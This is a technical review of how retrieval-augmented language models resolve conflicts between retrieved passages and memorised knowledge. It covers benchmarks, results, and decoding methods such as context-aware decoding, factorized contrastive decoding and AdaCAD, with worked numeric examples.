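# Making language models follow retrieved evidence over memorised knowledge during generation: contrastive decoding, attention and gradient methods, and their costs

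## Why a language model may answer from memory instead of the passage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents and adds them to a language model's prompt, and the model writes its answer with this text, the passage, available to it. Developers use RAG because a model's own knowledge stops where its training data stop, and because readers can check an answer that is based on a document. But the model also stores facts in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers call these facts the model's parametric knowledge or its memory. When memory and passage support different answers, the model sometimes gives the memorised one.

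Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave an example. They put a document into the prompt of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, which listed Argentina's football World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. The model answered "Two", which Shi and colleagues blamed partly on outdated training data. "Three" is still the right answer, since Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, as Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) mention in *Memory vs. Context?*

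One remedy is to retrain the model, and another is to leave its weights unchanged and correct the answer during generation. Some methods of the second kind compare the model's predictions with and without the passage. Others change how much attention the model gives to the passage, and others identify the internal components that produce the memorised answer and reduce their influence.

### How a model produces an answer

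A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_y is the logit of token y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. The program running the model picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

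Given the passage c, the question x and the answer so far, the model produces the contextual distribution, p(y_t | c, x, y_<t). Without the passage, it produces the prior distribution, p(y_t | x, y_<t). Suppose that "two" and "three" are the only candidates in the Argentina example, and that their logits are 6 and 3 without the passage and 5 and 4 with it. Softmax then gives them probabilities of 95% and 5% without the passage, and 73% and 27% with it. The passage makes "three" more than five times as likely, but greedy decoding still outputs "two". Contrastive decoding uses this shift by subtracting the prior distribution from the contextual one.

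A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents it in context. Each layer has many attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors of that token and the ones before it, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then sums the value vectors of those tokens in proportion to the weights and passes the sum on. No other component carries information between positions, so "2022" in the passage can affect the answer only through attention. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reviews earlier work that identified memory heads, which mainly pass on recalled facts, and context heads, which mainly pass on material from the prompt.

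In each layer of the network, the feed-forward layer comes after the attention heads and processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a large weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore its original size. Whatever it adds therefore depends only on the current vector and the weights, and much factual knowledge appears to be stored in those weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) supports this with an experiment in rewriting facts, where changes to feed-forward weights worked best in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. If this is right, the memorised "two" would enter the computation around the word "Argentina", and attention would carry it to the end of the prompt. When Fouilhé and colleagues converted the output of every layer into token probabilities,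 the memorised answer and the passage's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

The model first reads the whole prompt in one forward pass (one run of the network) and caches the key and value vectors of every token at every layer. Each later forward pass processes only the newest token, using the cached vectors to compute the distribution for the next one. A long passage therefore adds the most computation in the first pass. A method that also needs the prior distribution has to run a second stream in parallel, in which the model decodes a prompt without the passage, using a separate cache.

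### Conflict with memory and conflict among passages

A knowledge conflict here means that the passage and the model's parametric knowledge support different answers. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) follows a common, broader classification that also includes conflicts among retrieved passages and inconsistencies within the model's memory. For example, if a search returned one article from 2021 and another from 2023, the two could disagree about Argentina's titles regardless of what the model had memorised. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) studies conflicts among passages and distinguishes them from conflicts between passage and memory.

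In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT evidence against its memorised answers. It kept those answers 3.7% of the time when the prompt contained only contrary evidence, but 43.0% of the time when the prompt contained one contrary text and one supporting text. A test that includes both kinds of prompt can therefore make a model look far more attached to its memory than a test with a single passage would.

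RAG is also based on the assumption that the passage is more reliable than the model's memory. This assumption fails when the passage is wrong, and *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) disputes it.

### How researchers build the tests

Measuring this problem requires questions whose answers the model has memorised, paired with passages that give different answers. Most tests use counterfactual passages, which a program or another model has edited to contradict the memorised fact.

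NQ-Swap comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). Longpre and colleagues took Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with supporting documents, and kept the questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place. A program replaced every mention of the answer in the document with another answer from the dataset, normally one of the same type. In one altered document, the United States declared war on Taiwan rather than on Germany in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany". Human graders judged 84% of the replacements fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

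MemoTrap's prompts ask for a familiar saying with an unfamiliar ending, such as a quote that begins "Better late than" and ends in "early". A model that continues with "never" has followed its memory over the instruction. The test is useful for measuring how strongly a model favours a memorised phrase, but its prompts contain no passage, so it has little to do with reading a document.

CounterFact was originally made to evaluate edits to a model's weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes it as 21,919 records, each pairing a factual prompt with the true answer and a false one. Tests of whether a model follows the passage or its memory, such as those in *When Context Misleads* (2026), reuse these records with prompts that support the false answer, and count the true answer as the memorised one.

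*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConFiQA, a question set built from facts about entities on heavily visited Wikipedia pages, which a model is likely to have memorised. GPT-4 wrote a description containing each true fact, and a program then replaced the key entity and its aliases. ConFiQA has three parts of 6,000 questions each: single facts, chains of two to four facts with one altered, and chains with every fact altered. In one chain, the English footballer Bobby Moore becomes an American, and the question is who the head of state is in his country of citizenship.

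FaithEval has 4,992 pairs of question and passage, according to *aiXamine* (2025). In some pairs, the passage lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In others, the documents contradict each other and the model should report the contradiction. Only the remaining pairs, which have counterfactual passages, test whether a model follows the passage over its memory. Those passages are newly written to support a false answer, which makes them harder than passages with swapped names, as *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) points out.

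Results also differ with the scoring method. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it equals the reference after minor clean-up, such as removing punctuation. Token F1 gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the answer's tokens that occur in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's tokens that occur in the answer. If the reference is "three" and the model writes "Argentina has won three", exact match is 0, while precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4. On the single-fact part of ConFiQA, Llama 2 7B gave the passage's answer in 61.5% of its responses but reached an exact match of only 0.5%, because it answered in sentences. When another model judges the answers, its own memorised knowledge can also conflict with the passage. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the graders agreed with each other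 (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.79 against 0.90). In one case, GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the passage because the passage recommended motor oil for toothache.

Many studies also report the memorisation ratio of Longpre and colleagues:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

The numerator p_o is the share of responses that give the original, memorised answer, and p_s is the share that give the substituted one. The ratio leaves out all other responses, so a model that often gives a third, wrong answer can still have a low M_R.

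### How often memory wins

Published rates of answering from memory run from a few per cent to more than 80%, and much of the spread comes from differences in the passages. Longpre and colleagues tested versions of Google's T5 on questions that each had answered correctly with the unedited document. When the answer in the document was swapped for another, a model trained on Natural Questions went back to its original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions up to 75%. Xie and colleagues suspected that such edits left detectable inconsistencies. In their example, a sentence names London as the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. They instead had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting the false answer, and kept only questions on which a model's memorised answer was stable. Given only such evidence, GPT-4 kept its memorised answer 8.9% of the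 time. In 2024, by contrast, GPT-4o had a memorisation ratio of 82.5% on single facts in ConFiQA, whose passages are true descriptions with the entities exchanged.

Fouilhé and colleagues compared a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same statement, in 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The passage raised the share of answers taken from the prompt in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. Coherence probably doesn't fully explain the increase, though. In one 2.8-billion-parameter model, placing 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised that share from 29% to 93%. The same filler lowered it in some other model families.

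How certain a model is of a memorised fact also matters. Larger models tend to hold more facts and to fall back on them more often. On questions close to the training data, Longpre and colleagues found that the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Jeripity Venkata measured certainty by the monthly Wikipedia page views of a fact's subject. The study split 450 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, into three groups by page views and paired each question with a one-sentence false statement. Five models answered with the statement alone, after giving their own answer in an earlier turn of the conversation, and, on 100 of the questions, with an instruction to use only the document or only their own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false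 answer.

| Model | Statement alone | After its own answer | Told to use the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

The fame of a question's subject made little difference when the statement stood alone, except for Llama. It made a large difference once the model had committed itself. GPT-5.5 then adopted the false answer on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about famous ones. The paper's discussion of safety mistakenly attributes the 94.6% to well-known facts. Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement between Longpre's and Xie's results to the coherence of their passages, but these experiments never vary coherence,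 so evidence for this explanation has to come from comparisons like the one by Fouilhé and colleagues. The questions also lean heavily towards films and books.

Instructions affected that study's results more than anything else, and Sun and colleagues made the task their main variable. They found each model's memorised answer by asking in several wordings and keeping only consistent replies. They then supplied a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model's memorised answer was that ejected boulders cut the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party. They used every passage in five tasks: copying a sentence, answering from the passage alone, answering from memory alone, reporting both views, and answering from two passages as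 a RAG system would. Conflict hardly affected copying. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it had to answer from the passage alone, it was about 31 points less accurate with implausible passages than with agreeing ones.

That last result differs from the column of 100s in the table, even though both studies told the model to rely on the document. The passages probably explain the difference. Swapping one film director for another gives a model little reason to reject the sentence, whereas Sun and colleagues deliberately wrote passages that contradict common sense. Small changes in the prompt's wording can matter as much. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt ended in a plain question, but gave it 95% of the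 time when the prompt ended in an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course".

Recent commercial models usually follow a short, clear passage if nothing in the prompt calls on memory. They rely more on memory when the prompt allows both sources. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to choose the answer they judged correct when the two conflicted. GPT-5.1 gave a false passage's answer 42.7% of the time for events before its training cutoff and 92.0% of the time for later events, about which it had little memorised knowledge.

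GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the newest models in any of these studies, and there appear to be no comparable published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Methods that intervene during generation need a model's full probabilities or internal states, so researchers develop them mostly on open-weight models. The problem is plainer in those models. When given a bare false statement, the 31 models tested by Fouilhé and colleagues gave the memorised answer 24% of the time on average.

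## The case for contrasting predictions with and without the passage

A passage can change a model's probabilities a great deal without changing its answer, as in the Argentina example. Contrastive decoding amplifies these changes by further raising the scores of tokens that the passage makes more likely and further lowering the scores of those it makes less likely.

### From mutual information to context-aware decoding

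Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much one event changes the probability of another. For the passage c and a candidate token y_t, given the question and the answer so far, it is

PMI = log [ p(y_t | c, x, y_<t) / p(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

PMI is zero if the passage makes no difference to the token, positive if it makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. In the Argentina example, it is about 1.7 for "three" and −0.3 for "two", in natural logarithms. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) applies PMI to the problem of summaries that contain claims missing from the source document. It scores tokens by PMI when the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of uncertainty, exceeds a threshold, and by ordinary log-probability otherwise.

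PMI takes no account of how likely a token is in the first place. A token that rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a higher PMI than one that rises from 30% to 90%. Context-aware decoding (CAD), the method of Shi and colleagues, limits this problem by keeping the contextual distribution and multiplying it by the ratio inside the PMI, raised to the power of the contrast strength α:

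p̃(y_t) ∝ p(y_t | c, x, y_<t) · [ p(y_t | c, x, y_<t) / p(y_t | x, y_<t) ]^α

The logarithm of the right-hand side is (1 + α) times the contextual log-probability minus α times the prior log-probability. A log-probability is a logit minus the logarithm of the sum in the softmax. That sum is the same for every token, so it disappears when the result is normalised, which leaves the final form:

p̃(y_t) = softmax[ (1 + α) · logit(y_t | c, x, y_<t) − α · logit(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

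With α = 0 this is ordinary decoding. With α = 1, the logits in the Argentina example become 2·5 − 6 = 4 for "two" and 2·4 − 3 = 5 for "three", so the answer changes from "two" to "three". With α = 0.5, both logits are 4.5, so any α above 0.5 changes the answer. The program adds each chosen token to both prompts before it computes the next one, so both continue the same answer.

Image generators use the same formula to make a picture follow its text prompt more closely. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CAD as extrapolation because its output lies beyond the contextual distribution, in the direction away from the prior distribution.

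### The original results

Shi and colleagues tested CAD in 2023 on four families of open models, OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5, all long since superseded. Only FLAN-T5 had been trained to follow instructions. The researchers set α to 1 for tests of knowledge conflict and 0.5 for summaries. The table gives exact-match scores in per cent, first with ordinary decoding and then with CAD.

| Model | MemoTrap | Natural Questions, original passages | NQ-Swap |
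|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 32.5 → 44.5 | 29.2 → 32.2 | 18.8 → 36.9 |
| OPT 30B | 28.4 → 41.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 | 14.7 → 29.0 |
| GPT-Neo 3B | 22.5 → 47.3 | 31.9 → 39.9 | 19.1 → 41.2 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 37.1 → 57.3 | 22.8 → 32.1 | 16.1 → 36.8 |
| LLaMA 13B | 23.8 → 57.1 | 22.3 → 33.6 | 11.7 → 36.7 |
| LLaMA 30B | 25.8 → 50.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 9.6 → 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 69.2 → 72.2 | 81.8 → 80.3 | 71.4 → 73.3 |
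| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0 → 88.7 | 85.5 → 82.5 | 73.0 → 77.1 |

On NQ-Swap, LLaMA 30B's score nearly quadrupled. These gains partly reflect how badly the untuned models used passages. Even with the original passage, which contained the right answer, LLaMA 30B answered only 23.8% of the questions correctly, and CAD raised that score too. FLAN-T5 already followed most passages and gained much less. It also lost 1.5 to 3 points on the original passages, a drop that Shi and colleagues attributed to its earlier training on the same questions.

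They also reported that CAD's gains on MemoTrap and NQ-Swap grew with model size across OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The table only partly supports this, because OPT 13B gained 18 points on NQ-Swap and OPT 30B gained 14.

CAD also improved summaries of news articles. On one news collection, it raised LLaMA 30B's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, from 76.8 to 87.8. One article reported the death of an Irish actor called Lally. Ordinary decoding described a "Westminister actor" who had died aged 82, but neither detail was in the article. The CAD summary named two television series in which the article said Lally had appeared.

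### When the passage agrees with memory

With α = 1, a token's score is its contextual probability squared, divided by its prior probability. Two invented cases show what this does. In the first, the passage contradicts the model's memory, as in the Argentina example. In the second, both support answer A, and B is just another word in the passage.

| Case | Token | Without the passage | With the passage | CAD score | CAD probability |
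|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Two | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 9% |
| | Three | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.20 | 89% |
| | Other | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2% |
| Agreement | A | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 31% |
| | B | 0.005 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 69% |
| | Other | 0.195 | 0.05 | 0.01 | under 1% |

In the first case CAD corrects the answer. In the second, ordinary decoding would give the right answer with 85% probability, and CAD replaces it with B.

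This happens because CAD divides by the prior probability, so it boosts a token according to how many times more likely the passage makes it. No probability can exceed 1, so a token with a probability of 0.80 without the passage can become at most 1.25 times as likely with it, however clearly the passage states the answer. A token that starts at 0.005 can become up to 200 times as likely. CAD may therefore barely boost a well-memorised answer while strongly boosting an unexpected word from the passage.

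A smaller α would avoid the error here. According to Jiang and colleagues' formula for the α at which two tokens swap places, "Three" overtakes "Two" at about 0.09 and B overtakes A at about 0.73. Any α between these values gives the right answer in both cases, but the values differ from token to token, so later methods vary the strength of the contrast during generation.

Real models make the same mistake. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, asked Llama 3.1 8B who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, with a passage that listed "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Ordinary sampling gave the actor's name, and CAD gave "Zooey Rice". When they asked for a year in which the US hockey team won the Olympics, CAD changed the correct answer, "1960", to "not provided", although the year was in the passage. The contrast probably favours "not provided" because a model would hardly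 ever write it when asked the question without the passage.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports a similar case. A model correctly named Michael Gambon as the second actor to play Dumbledore, both without a passage and with one that stated the same fact. But with CAD, it named Richard Harris, the first actor in the role.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *ADACAD*, measured how much CAD lowers accuracy when the passage agrees with the model's memory. They had Llama 3 70B answer 500 questions from Natural Questions without a passage, then edited each passage to state the model's own answer. With these passages, accuracy was 88.2% under greedy decoding and 64.0% under CAD with α = 1. On NQ-Swap, CAD raised accuracy from 51.6% to 79.6%.

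CAD changes the model's predictions even when the passage agrees with what the model memorised. Shi and colleagues noted that the contrast has no effect if the passage does not affect the next token, because the two distributions are then equal. But a passage that agrees with the model still changes many probabilities. Wang and colleagues compared the ranking of the 20 most probable tokens before and after CAD and found a rank correlation of 0.56 on NQ-Swap and 0.57 on passages that agreed with the model, so CAD reordered the candidates about equally in both. Choosing a lower α for each test did not solve the problem. On five question sets without artificial conflicts, CAD with a tuned α of 0.25 or 0.5 averaged 59.2% with Llama 3 8B, against 62.9% for greedy decoding.

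If the division by the prior probability is the cause, the harm should be greatest for the answers the model is surest of. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Accept or Repair*, using correct and incorrect answers whose wording appeared in an ordinary passage, which states the true fact. They grouped the answers by the probability the model gave them without the passage, and CAD's losses were larger in the higher-probability groups.

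### Choosing what to subtract

CAD subtracts the model's prediction for the question alone, but removing the passage also changes the length and layout of the prompt, and an instruction such as "answer using the passage" no longer makes sense. The difference between the predictions with and without the passage therefore reflects more than the passage's content. One response is to change the contrast prompt.

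Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, used an irrelevant passage instead. Their reasoning was that retrieved text can be wrong, so a good answer should be plausible under both memory and the relevant passage, and implausible under an irrelevant one. Their rule is

softmax[ z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) ]

where z is the vector of logits for the question alone, z⁺ for the question with the relevant passage, and z⁻ for the question with the irrelevant passage. The contrast is added to the model's prior prediction, whereas CAD adds it to the contextual one. This makes a large difference. In terms of probabilities, the rule with α = 1 is the prior probability times the relevant-passage probability, divided by the irrelevant-passage probability. If an irrelevant passage had no effect on the model, the prior and the irrelevant-passage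 probabilities would cancel, and the result would be ordinary decoding with the relevant passage. With α = 1, the rule therefore corrects the output only as far as an irrelevant passage changes what the model would answer from memory.

The gains were correspondingly modest. On a conflict test that Zhao and colleagues built in the same way as NQ-Swap, four models with 11 to 70 billion parameters improved by 0.7 to 2.4 points over ordinary decoding. With original passages that contained the answer, Llama 2 70B rose from 56.1% to 58.9% on Natural Questions and from 76.1% to 78.4% on TriviaQA. On PopQA, where a search system supplied the passage, the model's score stayed at about 42.6% with a fixed α. Setting α from the model's confidence raised it to 44.3%.

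The choice of irrelevant passage had a small effect. The best results came from using the passage whose embedding (a vector representing its content) was furthest from that of the relevant passage. On Natural Questions, this scored 58.9%, compared with 56.7% for a randomly chosen passage. A fixed text about an uneventful midweek day scored 58.0%, and the same text with its words shuffled scored 57.2%.

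Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, changed the instruction instead. Their method runs the model once with the real instruction and once with a distorted one, and subtracts a fraction ε of the second set of logits from the first:

softmax[ z − ε·z̃ ]

They usually set ε to 0.3. Under greedy decoding, this method is equivalent to CAD with ε = α/(1 + α), because dividing CAD's combined logits by 1 + α doesn't change which token ranks first. An ε of 0.3 therefore corresponds to an α of about 0.43.

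Kim and colleagues distorted the instruction in four ways. They deleted and shuffled its words, removed it, replaced it with random words, or replaced it with a misleading one such as "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked." The misleading instruction worked best overall. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, it raised Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer, from 46.0 to 47.4 for an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 trained on instructions. Alpaca 7B, whose training had not included that collection of tasks, improved from 23.6 to 31.4. The distortions that hurt the model most when it answered from them directly were also the most useful to subtract.

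Kim and colleagues tested general instruction following, not conflicts between a passage and memory, but their idea applies easily to such conflicts. If the distorted instruction tells the model to ignore the passage, the subtracted prediction is the one the model would make from memory while the passage is still in the prompt.

### Contrasting the instruction and the passage separately

Lee, Park and Lim combined these two ideas in factorized contrastive decoding (FCD), published in November 2026. They divided a prompt into four parts: an instruction on how to use the passage, a sentence about the answer format, the passage, and the question. FCD uses two contrast prompts, each of which changes only one part. One replaces the instruction "Answer the question using the passage" with "Answer the question using your own knowledge and ignore the passage". The other replaces the passage with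 the one from a different test question.

Before choosing the strengths, the researchers measured how much the passage and the instruction each matter. Six models answered 200 questions from NQ-Swap and the same 200 questions with the original passages. The researchers then recomputed the log-probability of each answer's tokens under each contrast prompt. Replacing the passage lowered the log-probability by several nats, while replacing the instruction lowered it by a fraction of a nat. A drop of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. The median ratio between the two drops across the models was 22.

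That ratio exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it averages over all tokens, including those that are almost determined by the words before them. Lee, Park and Lim also measured the log-odds of the passage's answer against the memorised answer, which more closely reflects the choice between the two. In the median model, the passage moved these log-odds 7.3 times as far as the instruction did. The instruction still moved them by 1.4 to 8.4 nats, enough to reverse many answers. Replacing only the passage accounted for a median of 85% of the change that CAD's contrast prompt produced, so CAD mostly contrasts passages.

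The instruction's effect also depends more on conflict between the passage and memory than the passage's effect does. When the passages stated the true fact instead of an altered one, the median effect of the instruction fell by 59%, from 0.37 to 0.15 nats, while the passage's effect fell by 31%. The instruction's effect fell by the larger share in all six models, probably because "use your own knowledge" and "use the passage" lead to the same answer when the passage and memory agree. Subtracting the prediction under the first instruction from the prediction under the second then changes little, so a strong contrast of instructions should do less harm to correct answers than a strong contrast of passages.

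FCD accordingly gives each contrast its own strength:

s(y) = ℓ(y) + γ_D · (ℓ(y) − ℓ_D(y)) + γ_E · (ℓ(y) − ℓ_E(y))

ℓ is the log-probability of token y under the full prompt, ℓ_D under the prompt with the opposite instruction, and ℓ_E under the prompt with the other passage. The model samples its next token from s after the usual normalisation. Lee, Park and Lim chose γ_D = 1.0 and γ_E = 0.5 on a separate set of development questions and used them for every model and every test with a passage. Setting γ_D to zero and computing ℓ_E from the question alone gives CAD.

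The two invented cases show how the split can help. Suppose the other passage leaves the model with its probabilities from memory. Suppose also that the opposite instruction gives 0.70 for "Two" and 0.22 for "Three" in the contradiction case, and 0.84 for A and 0.08 for B in the agreement case, with 0.08 for other tokens in both. FCD then gives the right answer in both cases, with a probability of 84% for "Three" and 61% for A. In the contradiction case, the contrast of instructions pushes strongly towards "Three". In the agreement case, the contrast of passages still favours B, but at half strength it is too weak to overturn A, and the contrast of instructions adds little in either direction.

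Lee, Park and Lim tested FCD on four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They took counterfactual passages from NQ-Swap and FaithEval, and ordinary passages from the original versions of the NQ-Swap passages and two standard reading tests, SQuAD and HotpotQA. Compared with ordinary sampling, FCD scored 7.2 points higher on counterfactual passages and 0.8 points higher on ordinary ones. CAD scored 7.8 points higher on counterfactual passages but 2.1 points lower on ordinary ones. On ordinary passages, CAD wrongly answered 7.1% of the questions that sampling had answered correctly, compared with 3.7% for FCD.

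The ablations, which remove or change one element of the method at a time, show where the gain comes from. The table gives scores averaged over the six models, with strengths chosen by the same procedure for each variant.

| What the method subtracts | Strength | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary sampling) | – | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Opposite instruction only | 2.0 | 66.0 | 74.7 |
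| Another passage only | 1.0 | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Two other passages, averaged | 1.0 | 66.2 | 74.6 |
| One prompt with both changes | 1.0 | 67.3 | 74.1 |
| Both prompts, equal strengths | 1.0 and 1.0 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Question alone and another passage | 0.5 and 0.5 | 67.5 | 74.2 |
| Opposite instruction and another passage (FCD) | 1.0 and 0.5 | 67.4 | 75.5 |

The row for another passage only differs from Zhao and colleagues' rule because it adds the contrast to the full prompt's prediction, as CAD does. Averaging over two other passages brings no real gain, so running a third stream cannot by itself explain why FCD works. A single contrast prompt with both changes does as well as FCD on counterfactual passages, but FCD's separate contrast strengths add 1.1 to 1.4 points on ordinary passages.

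FCD also helps when the models already have better instructions. Telling them to follow the passage even when it contradicted their own knowledge raised scores for ordinary sampling by 3.4 points on NQ-Swap and 1.2 on FaithEval, and FCD added a further 6.5 and 7.3 points. On ConFiQA, which was not used to choose the strengths, FCD gained 7.1 points. When a passage lacked the answer and the prompt asked for the reply "unknown", the share of such replies rose from 44.1% to 50.0%.

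Results on MemoTrap also support changing only one part of the prompt. Subtracting the prediction for the unfinished quote without any instruction, as CAD would, raised accuracy by 3.1 points from 66.0%. Subtracting the prediction for a prompt that kept the instruction but asked for a different final word raised it by 6.0 points.

Nearly all of the 0.8-point average gain on ordinary passages comes from one model. Mistral 7B gained 7.0 points and Qwen3 4B gained 1.4, while the other four models lost between 0.2 and 1.7. Without Mistral, the average change is a loss of about 0.4 points, compared with 2.6 for CAD. Mistral also tended to answer in whole sentences, averaging 10.4 tokens compared with 4.8 for the other models. FCD shortened its answers to 7.5 tokens, which raises token F1 even if the content stays the same. On the larger Qwen3 32B, FCD gained 8.1 points on counterfactual passages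 and lost 2.2 on ordinary ones. These results suggest that FCD does much less harm than CAD to answers that were already right, but they don't show that it generally improves them.

Overriding memory also does not explain all of the gain on counterfactual passages. When the six models answered the NQ-Swap questions without a passage, their average F1 against the true answers was only 24.4, so on many questions they had no correct memorised answer for the passage to contradict. FCD gained 10.3 points on questions whose true answer a model had memorised and 6.7 points on the rest. Part of its benefit, and presumably of CAD's, seems to come from the contrast making models make closer use of the passage or answer more briefly, whether or not there is a conflict.

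## The case for adjusting the contrast to the detected conflict

Because the right contrast strength differs from token to token, several methods choose the strength or the rule separately for each token. Most of them run the same two streams as CAD and use the two predictions or the network's internal states to detect knowledge conflict. In the formulas below, p_c and z_c are the contextual distribution and its logits, and p_0 and z_0 are the prior distribution and its logits.

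### Separate rules for conflicting and non-conflicting tokens

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, sorted tokens into two groups. Their method, COIECD, builds on the observation that the text a language model generates usually stays within a narrow band of entropy. The information content of a token is I(y) = −log p_c(y), which is high for unlikely tokens, and entropy is the average information content over a whole distribution. Yuan and colleagues reasoned that if the passage agrees with memory, a token's information content should stay close to H_0, the entropy of the prior distribution:

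|I(y) − H_0| < γ

To turn this bound into a test, they normalised the differences over the vocabulary:

p_δ(y) = softmax[ I(y) − H_0 ]

A token counts as non-conflicting if p_δ(y) lies between (1/λ)·min p_δ and λ·max p_δ, with λ = 0.25. If only one token falls below the lower limit, that limit drops to zero, because a single stand-out token suggests that the model is confident. The score of each token is then

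- log p_0(y) + α·[log p_c(y) − log p_0(y)] if it is non-conflicting
- log p_c(y) + α·[log p_c(y) − log p_0(y)] if it is conflicting

Yuan and colleagues set α to 1, which cancels the prior terms in the rule for non-conflicting tokens and leaves ordinary decoding with the passage. Conflicting tokens get CAD's score.

The test also simplifies. H_0 is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax, and p_δ(y) is proportional to 1/p_c(y). The upper limit then affects only the least likely tokens. The lower limit marks tokens as conflicting when at least two have more than a quarter of the top token's probability. Unless the software keeps the absolute value from the original bound, the test therefore does not use the model's memory and detects whether the passage leaves the model undecided.

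This rule works on the invented cases. "Two" at 0.50 and "Three" at 0.40 both count as conflicting, so CAD's scores apply and "Three" wins. A, at 0.85, has no competing answer, so it keeps its lead. But the rule would miss a conflict in which the model, even when given the passage, still assigned its memorised answer a probability of 0.85.

The main experiment used ordinary question sets, in which some passages contradict the model's memorised knowledge and others don't. On Natural Questions, COIECD raised exact match from 46.5% to 47.4% for Llama 2 13B, from 19.7% to 30.1% for OPT 6.7B and from 46.0% to 48.8% for FLAN-T5 3B. CAD did almost as well on Llama 2 and OPT, but it lowered FLAN-T5's score to 38.9%. The benefit of sorting tokens was therefore clearest for FLAN-T5, which already followed passages well.

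### Divergence as the contrast strength

AdaCAD, the method of Wang and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no test with a continuous measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For two distributions P and Q with average M = ½(P + Q), it is

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ Σ_v P(v) log [P(v)/M(v)] + ½ Σ_v Q(v) log [Q(v)/M(v)]

With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. AdaCAD uses this number as the contrast strength in CAD's formula, and recomputes it at every token:

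α_t = JSD(p_0 ‖ p_c)

In the contradiction case, the divergence is 0.14. In the agreement case, it is 0.07. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

| Case | Token | Ordinary decoding | CAD, α = 1 | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction (α = 0.14) | Two | 50% | 9% | 43% |
| | Three | 40% | 89% | 49% |
| | Other | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| Agreement (α = 0.07) | A | 85% | 31% | 83% |
| | B | 10% | 69% | 12% |
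| | Other | 5% | under 1% | 4% |

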